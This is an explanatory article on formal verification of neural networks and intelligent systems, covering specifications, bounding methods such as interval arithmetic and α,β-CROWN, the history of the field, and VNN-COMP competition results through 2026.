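# Formal verification of intelligent systems: recent trends and likely directions

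## What does it mean to verify an intelligent system formally?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies, designs and checks systems using logic. Chip designers use it routinely, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry noted in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes in ordinary software. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to extend it to systems that learn from data: neural networks, the cars and aircraft they help steer, and the language models behind today's AI agents.

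The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In 1949 Alan Turing wrote a short paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, in which he proved that a program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. He proved a small fact about each instruction and joined these facts into a proof about the whole program. A year earlier he had described "unorganized machines", a simple ancestor of the neural network. Albarghouthi recounts this history in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) and adds that verification and neural network research then had almost no contact until very recently.

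For the purposes of proof, a neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and once it ends, the network is as definite a mathematical object as Turing's factorial program, though usually far larger.

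### Testing and proof

Dijkstra made the classic argument for proof in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so it has to get all of them right. Dijkstra concluded that no demonstration of correctness can be convincing if it treats the circuit as a black box, so one has to reason from the circuit's structure. His much-quoted corollary is that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

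Testing can show the absence of bugs in some cases. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a passed test establishes correctness for the input tested, and that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying every one. But there can be far too many inputs to try. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take just two values, there would be around 10²³⁶ pictures to try.

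### Stating what to prove

A proof requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the property, including the inputs for which it must hold. For the factorial program, the specification can be the mathematical definition of a factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, so Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic aim in deep learning. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, each with a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs (the postcondition).

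The most studied of these is local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same within a small region around a given input. For a picture of a handwritten 7, with each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the precondition might cover every picture in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original value. The postcondition then requires the network to give all of them the same label as the original. Other specifications come from engineering. Albarghouthi reproduces one for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own is fast, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Finding useful properties of this sort takes someone who knows aircraft, and Albarghouthi is among those who think finding them is harder than proving them.

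A counterexample is a concrete input for which the specification fails. In the digit example, it is a picture within the permitted distance that the network labels as a 1. Because a single counterexample refutes the property, testing a million pictures without finding one does not prove it.

Neural network verifiers automate the search for proofs and counterexamples, and they have had a yearly international competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 rules, which summarize what a verifier does. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification describes a counterexample, so a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description and disproves it by finding one that does. A correct proof or counterexample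 earns 10 points, running out of time or answering "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the input.

### An example with two neurons

Why a verifier should ever answer "unknown" about a fully known function is easiest to see on a small case. Let a network with two neurons compute

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

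and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. When x is positive the second term is zero and y = x. When x is negative the first term is zero and y = −x. So y is simply the absolute value of x, its true range is [0, 1], and the property holds with room to spare.

Interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to bound a network's output, carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation in turn:

1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
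2. ReLU turns the negative part of each interval into zero, so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1] as well.
3. Adding the lower bounds gives 0 and adding the upper bounds gives 2, so y lies in [0, 2].

Each step is correct, and y does lie in [0, 2]. But 2 is more than 1.5, so the calculation does not prove the property, and it does not refute it either. For y to equal 2, both neurons would have to output 1, which requires x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. The calculation missed this because it bounded each neuron separately, ignoring that they share an input. Albarghouthi calls this "non-relational" and gives a starker example, x + (−x), which is always zero even though interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

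The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If every value in the interval satisfies the property, so does every real output. If only some values do, the ones that violate it may be impossible outputs, so the bounds don't establish whether the property holds. Here is what the same interval shows for four properties.

| Property | Verdict from the interval [0, 2] | Truth |
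|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.5 | holds | true |
| y ≤ 1.5 | unknown | true |
| y ≤ 0.5 | unknown | false: x = 1 gives y = 1 |
| y ≥ 3 | violated | false for every x |

The two middle rows get the same verdict, although one property is true and the other is false. The answer for y ≤ 1.5 therefore has to be "unknown", because "false" would mean that a counterexample exists, and none does.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, state the rule generally for a property of the form g ≥ 0; here g = 1.5 − y. If the lower bound on g is at least zero, the property holds. If the upper bound is below zero, every input is a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds are inconclusive, as they are for the two-neuron network, where they run from −0.5 to 1.5. Splitting that network's input range at zero and bounding g on each half separately is enough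 to settle the question. Branch and bound repeats this kind of splitting until the bounds decide every part.

A verifier is sound if whatever it declares proved is true. Boetius and colleagues also require that any counterexample it returns be genuine. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Interval arithmetic on its own is sound but incomplete. Neither property guarantees the other or makes a verifier useful: one that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "holds" is complete. Soundness matters more for safety. A sound but incomplete method may fail to prove a true property, but, as *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) stresses, any proof it does find is valid. A complete verifier may also take too long to be practical.

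### The main families of method

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving turns the verification question into a logical formula. An SMT solver determines whether any values of the variables make the formula true. A ReLU with input v and output w becomes two statements: if v > 0 then w = v, and if v ≤ 0 then w = 0. Joining these statements for every neuron gives a formula whose length grows in proportion to the size of the network. One then adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. For the two-neuron network, the solver looks for an x between −1 and 1 with y > 1.5. None exists, so it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. With a limit of 0.5, it would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1. *VeriFlow* (2024) describes such tools as precise but slow. Each ReLU whose input might have either sign creates two cases, and in the worst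 case the number of combinations doubles with every such neuron. Networks with curved activation functions are harder still. Albarghouthi notes that the best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced for ordinary programs in 1977, runs a program on whole sets of values at once. To keep the computation feasible, it uses only sets with convenient shapes. Intervals are the simplest, and the calculation that ended in [0, 2] was an abstract interpretation. Zonotopes, symmetrical figures whose coordinates can share common terms, preserve some of the relations between neurons that intervals lose. General polyhedra can preserve more, but they require more computation. Because the method does not depend on the network being made of straight pieces, it works on many more kinds of network.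 *NLP Verification* (2024) weighs this advantage against the loss of completeness. In its basic form the method also returns no counterexample, so when a proof fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the property is false or the bounds were too loose.

Model checking suits systems that move from state to state. The checker explores every state that the system can reach and looks for a forbidden one, such as a road junction where two crossing directions both have a green light. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there, which Seshia and colleagues call an error trace. They list device drivers and cache coherence protocols (the rules that keep copies of the same data consistent inside a computer) among the traditional successes of formal verification. The number of states multiplies with every component added, so engineers usually check a simplified model. A car's position and speed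 vary continuously, so it has no finite list of states. For such a system, engineers can instead use reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the car can enter over a period of time.

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs as code for a machine to check; Lean is a prominent one. The properties can be much richer than those that automatic solvers handle, for instance that a sorting program works on lists of any length. The burden of finding the proof falls on whoever writes it. Trust in the result rests on the kernel, the small part of the assistant that checks every proof step against fixed rules of logic. A proof may be long, ugly or the work of an unreliable author, and if the kernel is correct, a false step will still not pass. The best-known product of this kind of work is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Research Priorities for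 Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites its machine-checked proof as a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. (Programmers call that core a kernel too, but the two uses of the word have nothing to do with each other.)

### What a proof is about

Every proof is relative to a specification and to a model of the system. In Seshia and colleagues' notation, the inputs to verification are a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ. For the two-neuron network, the proof establishes that the output never exceeds 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The output is 2 at x = 2, but the proof is still valid because its precondition excludes that input. Dijkstra, in *A position paper on Software Reliability*, treated a specification as a contract under which the programmer is responsible for any failure to meet it, and users who go beyond it do so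 at their own risk.

A formal guarantee also depends on the model, though this condition is less visible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that formal guarantees "are only as good as the model", and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that the formal artefact must correspond to the deployed system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for AI safety research, credits formal verification with a "100% guarantee", but only "given specified assumptions". The assumptions needed depend on what the proof is about, and people use "verification of AI" for proofs about at least four different objects.

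The system being verified can be a trained network by itself, as in VNN-COMP. The formal model is then unusually faithful, because the verifier reads the network's actual weights. The guarantee covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a proof of local robustness around an image of a handwritten 7 establishes that nearby images get the same label as the original, even if the network wrongly labels the original as a 1.

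Verifying a machine that contains a network differs from verifying the network alone, because the machine's actions change what its sensors report next. In the terminology of CORA, a verifier from Munich, open-loop verification covers only the network, while closed-loop verification also covers the system it controls, such as a car that must keep a safe distance over some stretch of time. The closed loop can be easier to specify. Seshia and colleagues argue that nobody may ever write a formal specification for recognising pedestrians, whereas "keep a minimum distance from any object" is simple to state and does not mention the network. But S must now include the dynamics of the car, and E the traffic around it. In a city at rush hour, they warn, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and an environment model broad enough to be safe would produce too many false alarms to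 be useful.

Formal verification can also cover the software around a model: the scaffolding that passes a language model's requests to other programs, the barriers that confine it, and the operating system underneath. Most of this is conventional code, so conventional methods can be applied to it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* already distinguished building AI on verified foundations, such as seL4, from verifying the design of the AI itself. The distinction has become more important as models have grown. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged that existing methods could give no strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems (the most capable models of the day), and listed scaffolding and containment measures among the things to verify instead. A proof can show, for example, that a program inside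 a sandbox cannot write to files outside it. That proof holds whatever the language model outputs, but it does not show that the output is honest or competent.

The last object is code that an AI wrote. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on using language models to construct proofs about programs in Lean, presents verification as an alternative to accepting large amounts of code generated from a vague request. The model in such a proof is a mathematical description of the programming language, and the proof does not depend on who or what wrote the code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes proofs about an AI system or its output relative to a model of the world, likewise does not specify how the AI is built or whether anyone can interpret it. An AI may also write the proof, provided that something independent of the AI checks it.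 *Accountable partial understanding* uses this check to distinguish a verified claim from a generated assertion. Such a proof covers only the program it was written for, so each new program from the same AI needs its own proof.

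## How did the research field form, and how large is it?

Engineers first tried to verify neural networks in the early 2000s, mostly because they hoped to use them in aircraft. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) mentions those attempts but traces the research that followed to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey and so are partly crediting themselves. A 2016 blog post by a computer scientist who had gone looking for such work, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, offers some independent support, describing the same paper as the first relevant one that turned up.

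### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that a network's output always stays within given bounds. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace the network with a simpler, abstract one that over-approximates its outputs.
2. Use a model checker to find out whether the abstract network can leave the bounds. If it cannot, neither can the original, and the proof is complete.
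3. If the model checker finds an input that takes the abstract network out of bounds, run the original network on that input. If the original leaves the bounds too, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, like the impossible output of 2 in the two-neuron network. Make the abstract network a closer match to the original and start again.

They tried this on a network that predicted the position of the end of an industrial robot arm from its six joint angles. The network had three neurons between its inputs and its outputs, and they trained it on 141 examples, apparently in 0.64 seconds. The proof succeeded. They also found that adding the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retraining the network moved its outputs closer to the safe range.

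The 2016 blog post combines admiration with some blunt objections. An engineer who needs outputs within a certain range can simply clip them. A robot arm's position can be calculated from its joint angles using geometry, so nobody needs a neural network to predict it. It was also unclear what "safe" would mean for a network that labels pictures, because a label has no upper or lower bound. And the network was tiny, while a beginner's exercise in recognising handwritten digits already used 60,000 training examples and layers of tens or hundreds of neurons.

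Adversarial examples gave researchers a property to prove about classification networks. In 2014 and 2015, two groups showed that very small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make even the best networks misclassify it. Leofante and colleagues credit these discoveries with reviving interest in verification. Local robustness means that no such change to a given input alters its label, and it can be stated without formally defining classes such as "cat". Pulina and Tacchella had already applied SMT solvers to small networks, and others tried to scale up that approach and related ones. Their efforts included Reluplex, a 2017 solver designed for ReLU networks.

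### The "Verified AI" agenda

In early 2016, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggested that verifying an AI system's design would be most feasible if the system consisted of separate modules, because engineers could combine guarantees about each module into a guarantee about the whole. That July, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published the first version of their own agenda in response to a call for white papers from a Carnegie Mellon University workshop on safety and control for AI. They were less sure about modules, noting that engineers had theories for composing digital circuits from parts but none for composing systems that mix learned and conventional components.

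They listed five problems: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, building the computational tools, and designing systems that are correct from the start. They proposed a line of research for each.

Seshia and colleagues proposed that a system should identify the assumptions it makes about its environment and monitor them while it runs. For the car that must keep a minimum distance from every object, designers look for an assumption A, perhaps about how fast nearby vehicles move, such that the car keeps its distance whenever A is true. The car then checks A as it drives. Ideally, A would restrict the environment as little as possible, but sensors must be able to check it quickly. A human driver may also need to understand A, so that the car can explain why it can no longer guarantee the distance. Seshia and colleagues had managed to extract such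 assumptions only in simple cases.

Formal methods usually specify properties that are either true or false, whereas machine learning trains systems with costs or rewards that come in degrees. If a car must keep a minimum distance, falling short by a centimetre and falling short by five metres both violate the property, but training requires a measure that distinguishes them. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommended specification languages that measure how well a system satisfies a property. For components that nobody can specify exactly, such as an object recogniser, they suggested inferring a likely specification from observed behaviour.

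A proof about a system may stop holding if the system keeps learning, so verification would have to anticipate the changes or be repeated as they happen. For tools, they asked for methods to handle probabilities and to generate realistic training and test data. They also wanted to build learned components from the specification and to combine proofs made at design time with checks at run time.

The agenda also defines formal verification broadly. It includes simulation guided by a formal specification, even if the simulation only searches for violations and proves nothing. The field is much larger under that definition than under one that counts only proofs.

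### Where the communities met

Work on these problems needed people from formal methods, machine learning and control engineering, who mostly attended different conferences. The organisers of VNN-COMP trace it to a 2019 symposium of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, a year before the first competition. By 2022 they were holding it together with FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems with learned components. FoMLAS met at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference on formal methods. A second workshop, WOLVERINE (*Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks*), invited machine learning and formal methods researchers to round-table discussions of open problems. About 30 people attended each of its sessions in Paris in 2023.

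The International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) succeeded the two workshops and met in Montreal in 2024. Its programme committee included Pulina, Tacchella and researchers from NASA, VMware and the German research organisation Fraunhofer (Katz, 2024, *Call for Papers*). Katz called the meeting the seventh because the organisers counted the earlier workshops. The publisher started counting in 2024, so the 2026 symposium is the ninth in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) and the third in the published proceedings.

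SAIV remains small. The *Preface* to its 2025 proceedings (Giacobbe and Lukina, 2026) reports 28 submissions and 13 accepted papers, including eight regular papers and one case study. *AI Verification* reports 34 submissions and 17 full papers for the 2026 meeting in Lisbon. CAV, which met in the same city that month, had 319 submissions, more than nine times as many (*Computer Aided Verification*). SAIV's share of the field is hard to judge from these figures because CAV also publishes work on neural networks.

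Machine learning and AI conferences have also hosted events on formal methods. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop called *VerifAI* in 2025 and a second in April 2026. One of VNN-COMP's organisers had a paper at the first. AAAI's conference in January 2026 had a half-day introduction to VNN-COMP and a separate workshop, *P-AI-FM-26*, on "post-AI formal methods".

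Control researchers have had a competition category for systems steered by neural networks since at least 2019, at ARCH-COMP. *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems*, by Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker, reports on a four-day meeting about autonomous machines held in Japan in October 2023. At the AAAI session on VNN-COMP, the organisers gave vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements, as a reason to care about verification.

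### Public funders

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported formal methods for conventional software before it turned to learning systems. Its HACMS programme aimed to build high-assurance software from scratch. Two later programmes were closer to the concerns of Seshia and colleagues. Through Assured Autonomy, DARPA sought ways to assure machines that learn, beginning at design time and continuing during operation as the machines and their surroundings change. Through ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), it sought systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which it hoped would be easier to trust.

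European funders have supported related work. The website of VeriLearn, a 2023 workshop on verifying learning systems, lists two EU projects, TAILOR and TUPLES, and a Belgian one that shares the workshop's name. Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, is interested in the subject, and Nora Ammann of ARIA gave an invited talk at SAIV in 2025.

### Counting the papers

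Newcomb and Ochoa attempted a systematic survey of the literature in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (February 2026). They searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed experimental work from 2020 to June 2025 and found 916 papers: 215 in IEEE Xplore, 300 in the ACM Digital Library, 266 in ScienceDirect and 135 in Springer's library. After checking titles and abstracts for relevance, they kept 46, including 22 from Springer, and assigned each to one of eight categories.

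| Category | What the method does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | Computes a set that contains every output the network can produce | 12 |
| SMT solving and abstraction refinement | Searches for a counterexample by logic, often in a simplified network | 11 |
| Model checking | Explores the states of a simplified model of the system | 9 |
| Runtime verification | Checks behaviour against a formal property during operation | 7 |
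| Integer programming | Turns the network and the property into linear constraints, some over whole numbers | 4 |
| Shielding | Corrects a learning agent's unsafe actions before it takes them | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | Scores each state for safety and allows only actions that keep the score high enough | 1 |
| Risk verification | Estimates from recorded runs how badly a system might violate a property | 1 |

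Half the papers fall into the first two categories, while three categories have only one paper each. Language models hardly appear. The one paper on chatbots describes a monitor that checks whether a conversation follows a set protocol, and the monitor relies on the chatbot software to convert each message into structured data.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe the yearly output as steady, with a peak in 2023, but they also conclude that interest is increasing. Going by the dates in their reference list, there were 2 papers in 2020, 8 in 2021, 8 in 2022, 14 in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 8 in the first half of 2025. These counts vary too much for "steady" to describe them well. They are also too small to establish growth or decline, since a few acceptances at one conference could create or remove a peak.

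The search was narrow. A paper generally had to match all five groups of terms, covering machine learning, formal methods, safety, safety-critical systems, and either "testing" or "traditional verification". A title filter cut Springer's results from 705 to 135. Newcomb and Ochoa then dropped papers on cybersecurity and papers that used neither "formal methods" nor "formal verification". They acknowledge that their choice of libraries and search terms limited what they found.

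The review leaves out important work. None of its 46 papers comes from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three best-known machine learning conferences. One of the papers uses α,β-CROWN, a prominent neural network verifier, but the review includes none of the papers in which the tool's developers presented it. The review also omits an account of VNN-COMP's first three years, although it includes another article from the same volume, volume 25 of a Springer journal on software tools.

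These omissions affect the gaps that Newcomb and Ochoa identify. They call for common benchmarks and evaluation metrics as future work, although VNN-COMP had supplied both for neural network verifiers since 2020. They also report that all but two of the methods apply only after training. That is true of their sample, but research on certified training, which trains networks to be easier to verify, appears mostly at the conferences they did not search.

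Their finding on scalability is better supported, because Leofante and colleagues identified the same problem in 2018 from a different set of papers. Their finding that real-world validation is lacking is also plausible, since many of the 46 papers report only small, specialised tests and just seven fully discuss their own limitations. Exceptions include a flight test of a neural network for avoiding collisions.

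No comparable count is available to check the total. Newcomb and Ochoa found that earlier systematic reviews covered related topics, such as certification, but did not focus on formal verification. As a rough comparison, SAIV's 2026 proceedings alone contain more full papers than the review found for any single year, although SAIV also accepts work that uses AI to improve formal methods. The 46 papers are best read as a sample of one part of the field and are a poor guide to its size.

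Even a complete count of papers would measure research rather than practical use. A company that verifies its own controller has little reason to publish the proof, and the review excluded unpublished reports. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, offers a library for verifying neural networks, but counting papers can't show how many customers rely on it. Changes in publishing can also raise the count without any change in practical use. Since 2025, people who enter a tool or propose a benchmark for VNN-COMP have been able to publish a short paper about it in SAIV's proceedings, an option Wooding describes as a way to encourage participation.

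## How have neural network verifiers changed since 2017, and how far do they scale?

In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and tested it on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Developers still test their verifiers on those networks, but the best tools now work differently from Reluplex.

### Reluplex and the number of cases

Verifying a network without ReLUs would be easy. Its neurons would only multiply and add, so the network and a typical specification would form a set of linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers can handle many thousands of those. Each ReLU has two cases, which makes the problem nonlinear. Choosing one case for every neuron makes it linear again, but 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

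Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as it can:

1. It treats each neuron's input v and output w as separate variables and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. For the moment it ignores the rule that w = max(0, v).
2. If a neuron's values break that rule, for instance v = −1 and w = 2, it changes one of them and lets the simplex method restore the linear constraints.
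3. If the same neuron keeps needing repair, it splits the problem into two cases, v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0, and works on each separately.
4. If it reaches values that satisfy everything, it has found a counterexample. If no case has a solution, the property holds.

Reluplex can often finish without splitting most of the neurons. But each split can double the remaining work, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that shows why. Manino turns random logical formulas into ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.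 This limit concerns the worst case, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 of Manino's instances, which have up to 100 logical variables each.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

The method that displaced Reluplex first computes quick, approximate bounds and splits the problem only where those bounds are too loose. Its best-known implementation is α,β-CROWN, which was developed from a 2018 algorithm called CROWN.

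Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Researchers call such a neuron stable, and it needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

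In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding them cancels the two x terms and gives y ≤ 1, which proves y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic could not prove this because, unlike the lines, it does not record how each neuron depends on x.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lines give y ≥ x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes they give y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. Since every permitted slope gives a sound bound, the verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. α-CROWN, whose α refers to these slopes, does this with gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks.

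In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards. It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, or its lower line if the coefficient is negative. That leaves a linear function of the layer before. Repeating the step gives a linear function of the inputs. When each input has its own range, the verifier can easily find this function's largest value by setting every input to one end of its range. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. The same approach works for curved functions such as the sigmoid, with different lines.

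### Splitting what the bounds leave open

Straight-line bounds can still be too loose to prove a true property. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but the verifier has to bound it using the upper line for one neuron and the lower line for the other. The best upper bound it can get is 0.5, with α = ½, so it cannot prove that the difference stays below 0.25.

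Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem, just as it proves y ≤ 1.5 for the earlier network. On each half both neurons are stable, so the bounds are exact and the difference is zero.

A verifier can split either the range of an input or the two cases of a neuron. Splitting inputs works well when there are few. For a picture with thousands of pixels, tools usually split neurons instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for smaller problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

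When a verifier splits a neuron deep inside a network, the assumption that the neuron's input z is positive doesn't correspond to a simple range for each of the network's inputs, so the verifier may include inputs that don't belong to that case. β-CROWN addresses this by adding a term βz, with β ≥ 0, to the upper bound. The bound remains valid because βz is never negative in that case. For example, suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, the case is x ≥ 0, and the upper bound is −x. The bound's largest value is 1, at x = −1, which is outside the case. Adding βx with β = 1 turns the bound into 0, the true maximum for x ≥ 0.

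A typical run first searches for a counterexample with an attack that follows the network's gradients. If the attack fails, the verifier uses branch and bound, processing many subproblems in parallel on the GPU until none remain or time runs out. α,β-CROWN adds constraints called cutting planes to tighten the bounds. In 2025 its developers introduced a technique that discards parts of a subproblem already known to be safe. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the developers' claim that the technique more than halves the running time when verifying certain stability properties of controllers.

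SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how much splitting matters. It runs the attack and computes straight-line bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The two were much closer on counterexamples, where SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182.

### ACAS Xu as a yardstick

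The collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex work belong to a system called ACAS Xu. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. VNN-COMP uses ten properties, four for all 45 networks and six for one network each, which makes 186 instances.

Verification originally took from seconds to days per instance, and for some instances it never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten.

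Newer hardware accounts for only some of this, because the tool nnenum solved 183 of the 186 correctly without a GPU. The tightness of the bounds also matters a great deal. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested MathWorks' verification library on 40 ACAS Xu instances. The library offered only interval bounds for this kind of specification and proved none of the 40. Their own tool used a tighter approximation and proved 19, taking less than a second per instance on average.

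The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading tools, though the same networks can still be hard to verify for other properties. On a 2026 benchmark named "isomorphic ACAS Xu", α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

### What VNN-COMP measures

VNN-COMP's organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chooses whether it wants a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits, normally up to six hours for the whole benchmark. Speed within the limit doesn't affect the points for a correct answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track.

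The table shows the results for 2025 and 2026, with solved instances from the regular track. The 2025 results use the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples, but the same three tools led under either rule.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, regular + extended | 16 + 9 | 24 + 6 |
| First | α,β-CROWN: 2,575 solved | α,β-CROWN: 3,164 solved |
| Second | NeuralSAT: 2,437 | Vibecheck: 3,108 |
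| Third | PyRAT: 2,092 | PyRAT: 2,679 |
| Fourth | CORA: 1,872 | NeuralSAT: 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 instances in the regular track in 2026. That percentage makes the field look slightly better than it is, because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, in which networks with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) classify sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of numbers. Without that benchmark, the figure is 91%. The rise from 2,575 to 3,164 instances solved is also weak evidence of progress, because the benchmarks changed. The organisers in both years suggested adding benchmarks designed to track year-to-year progress.

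Participants also influence what the competition tests. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. This doesn't explain the team's victory, because α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on all 17 others and fell short only on three of the seven. A more serious concern is that teams tune their tools for the competition, so an engineer who downloads one of these verifiers may not get the same results without similar expertise.

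### Why the best tools became alike

In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later. The method suits GPUs because they can bound many subproblems at once, whereas Reluplex repairs one neuron after another, which is harder to run in parallel. It also suits a contest with short time limits, because bounds that are quick to compute settle most subproblems early, and the verifier needs exponentially many splits only if the bounds keep failing.

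Other approaches have absorbed parts of the method. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, keeps the structure of an SMT solver, including learning from combinations of choices that failed, but uses bounds to rule combinations out. PyRAT and CORA start from zonotopes but also split problems and use GPUs. PyRAT's team chose a machine without a GPU in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026, when the top eight tools all ran on GPU machines. However, NNV, which finished fifth in 2026, does most of its work on CPUs and uses a different kind of set.

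Vibecheck first competed in 2026 and came second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a person's instructions. In the regular track, it scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. Wehbe and Bak's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

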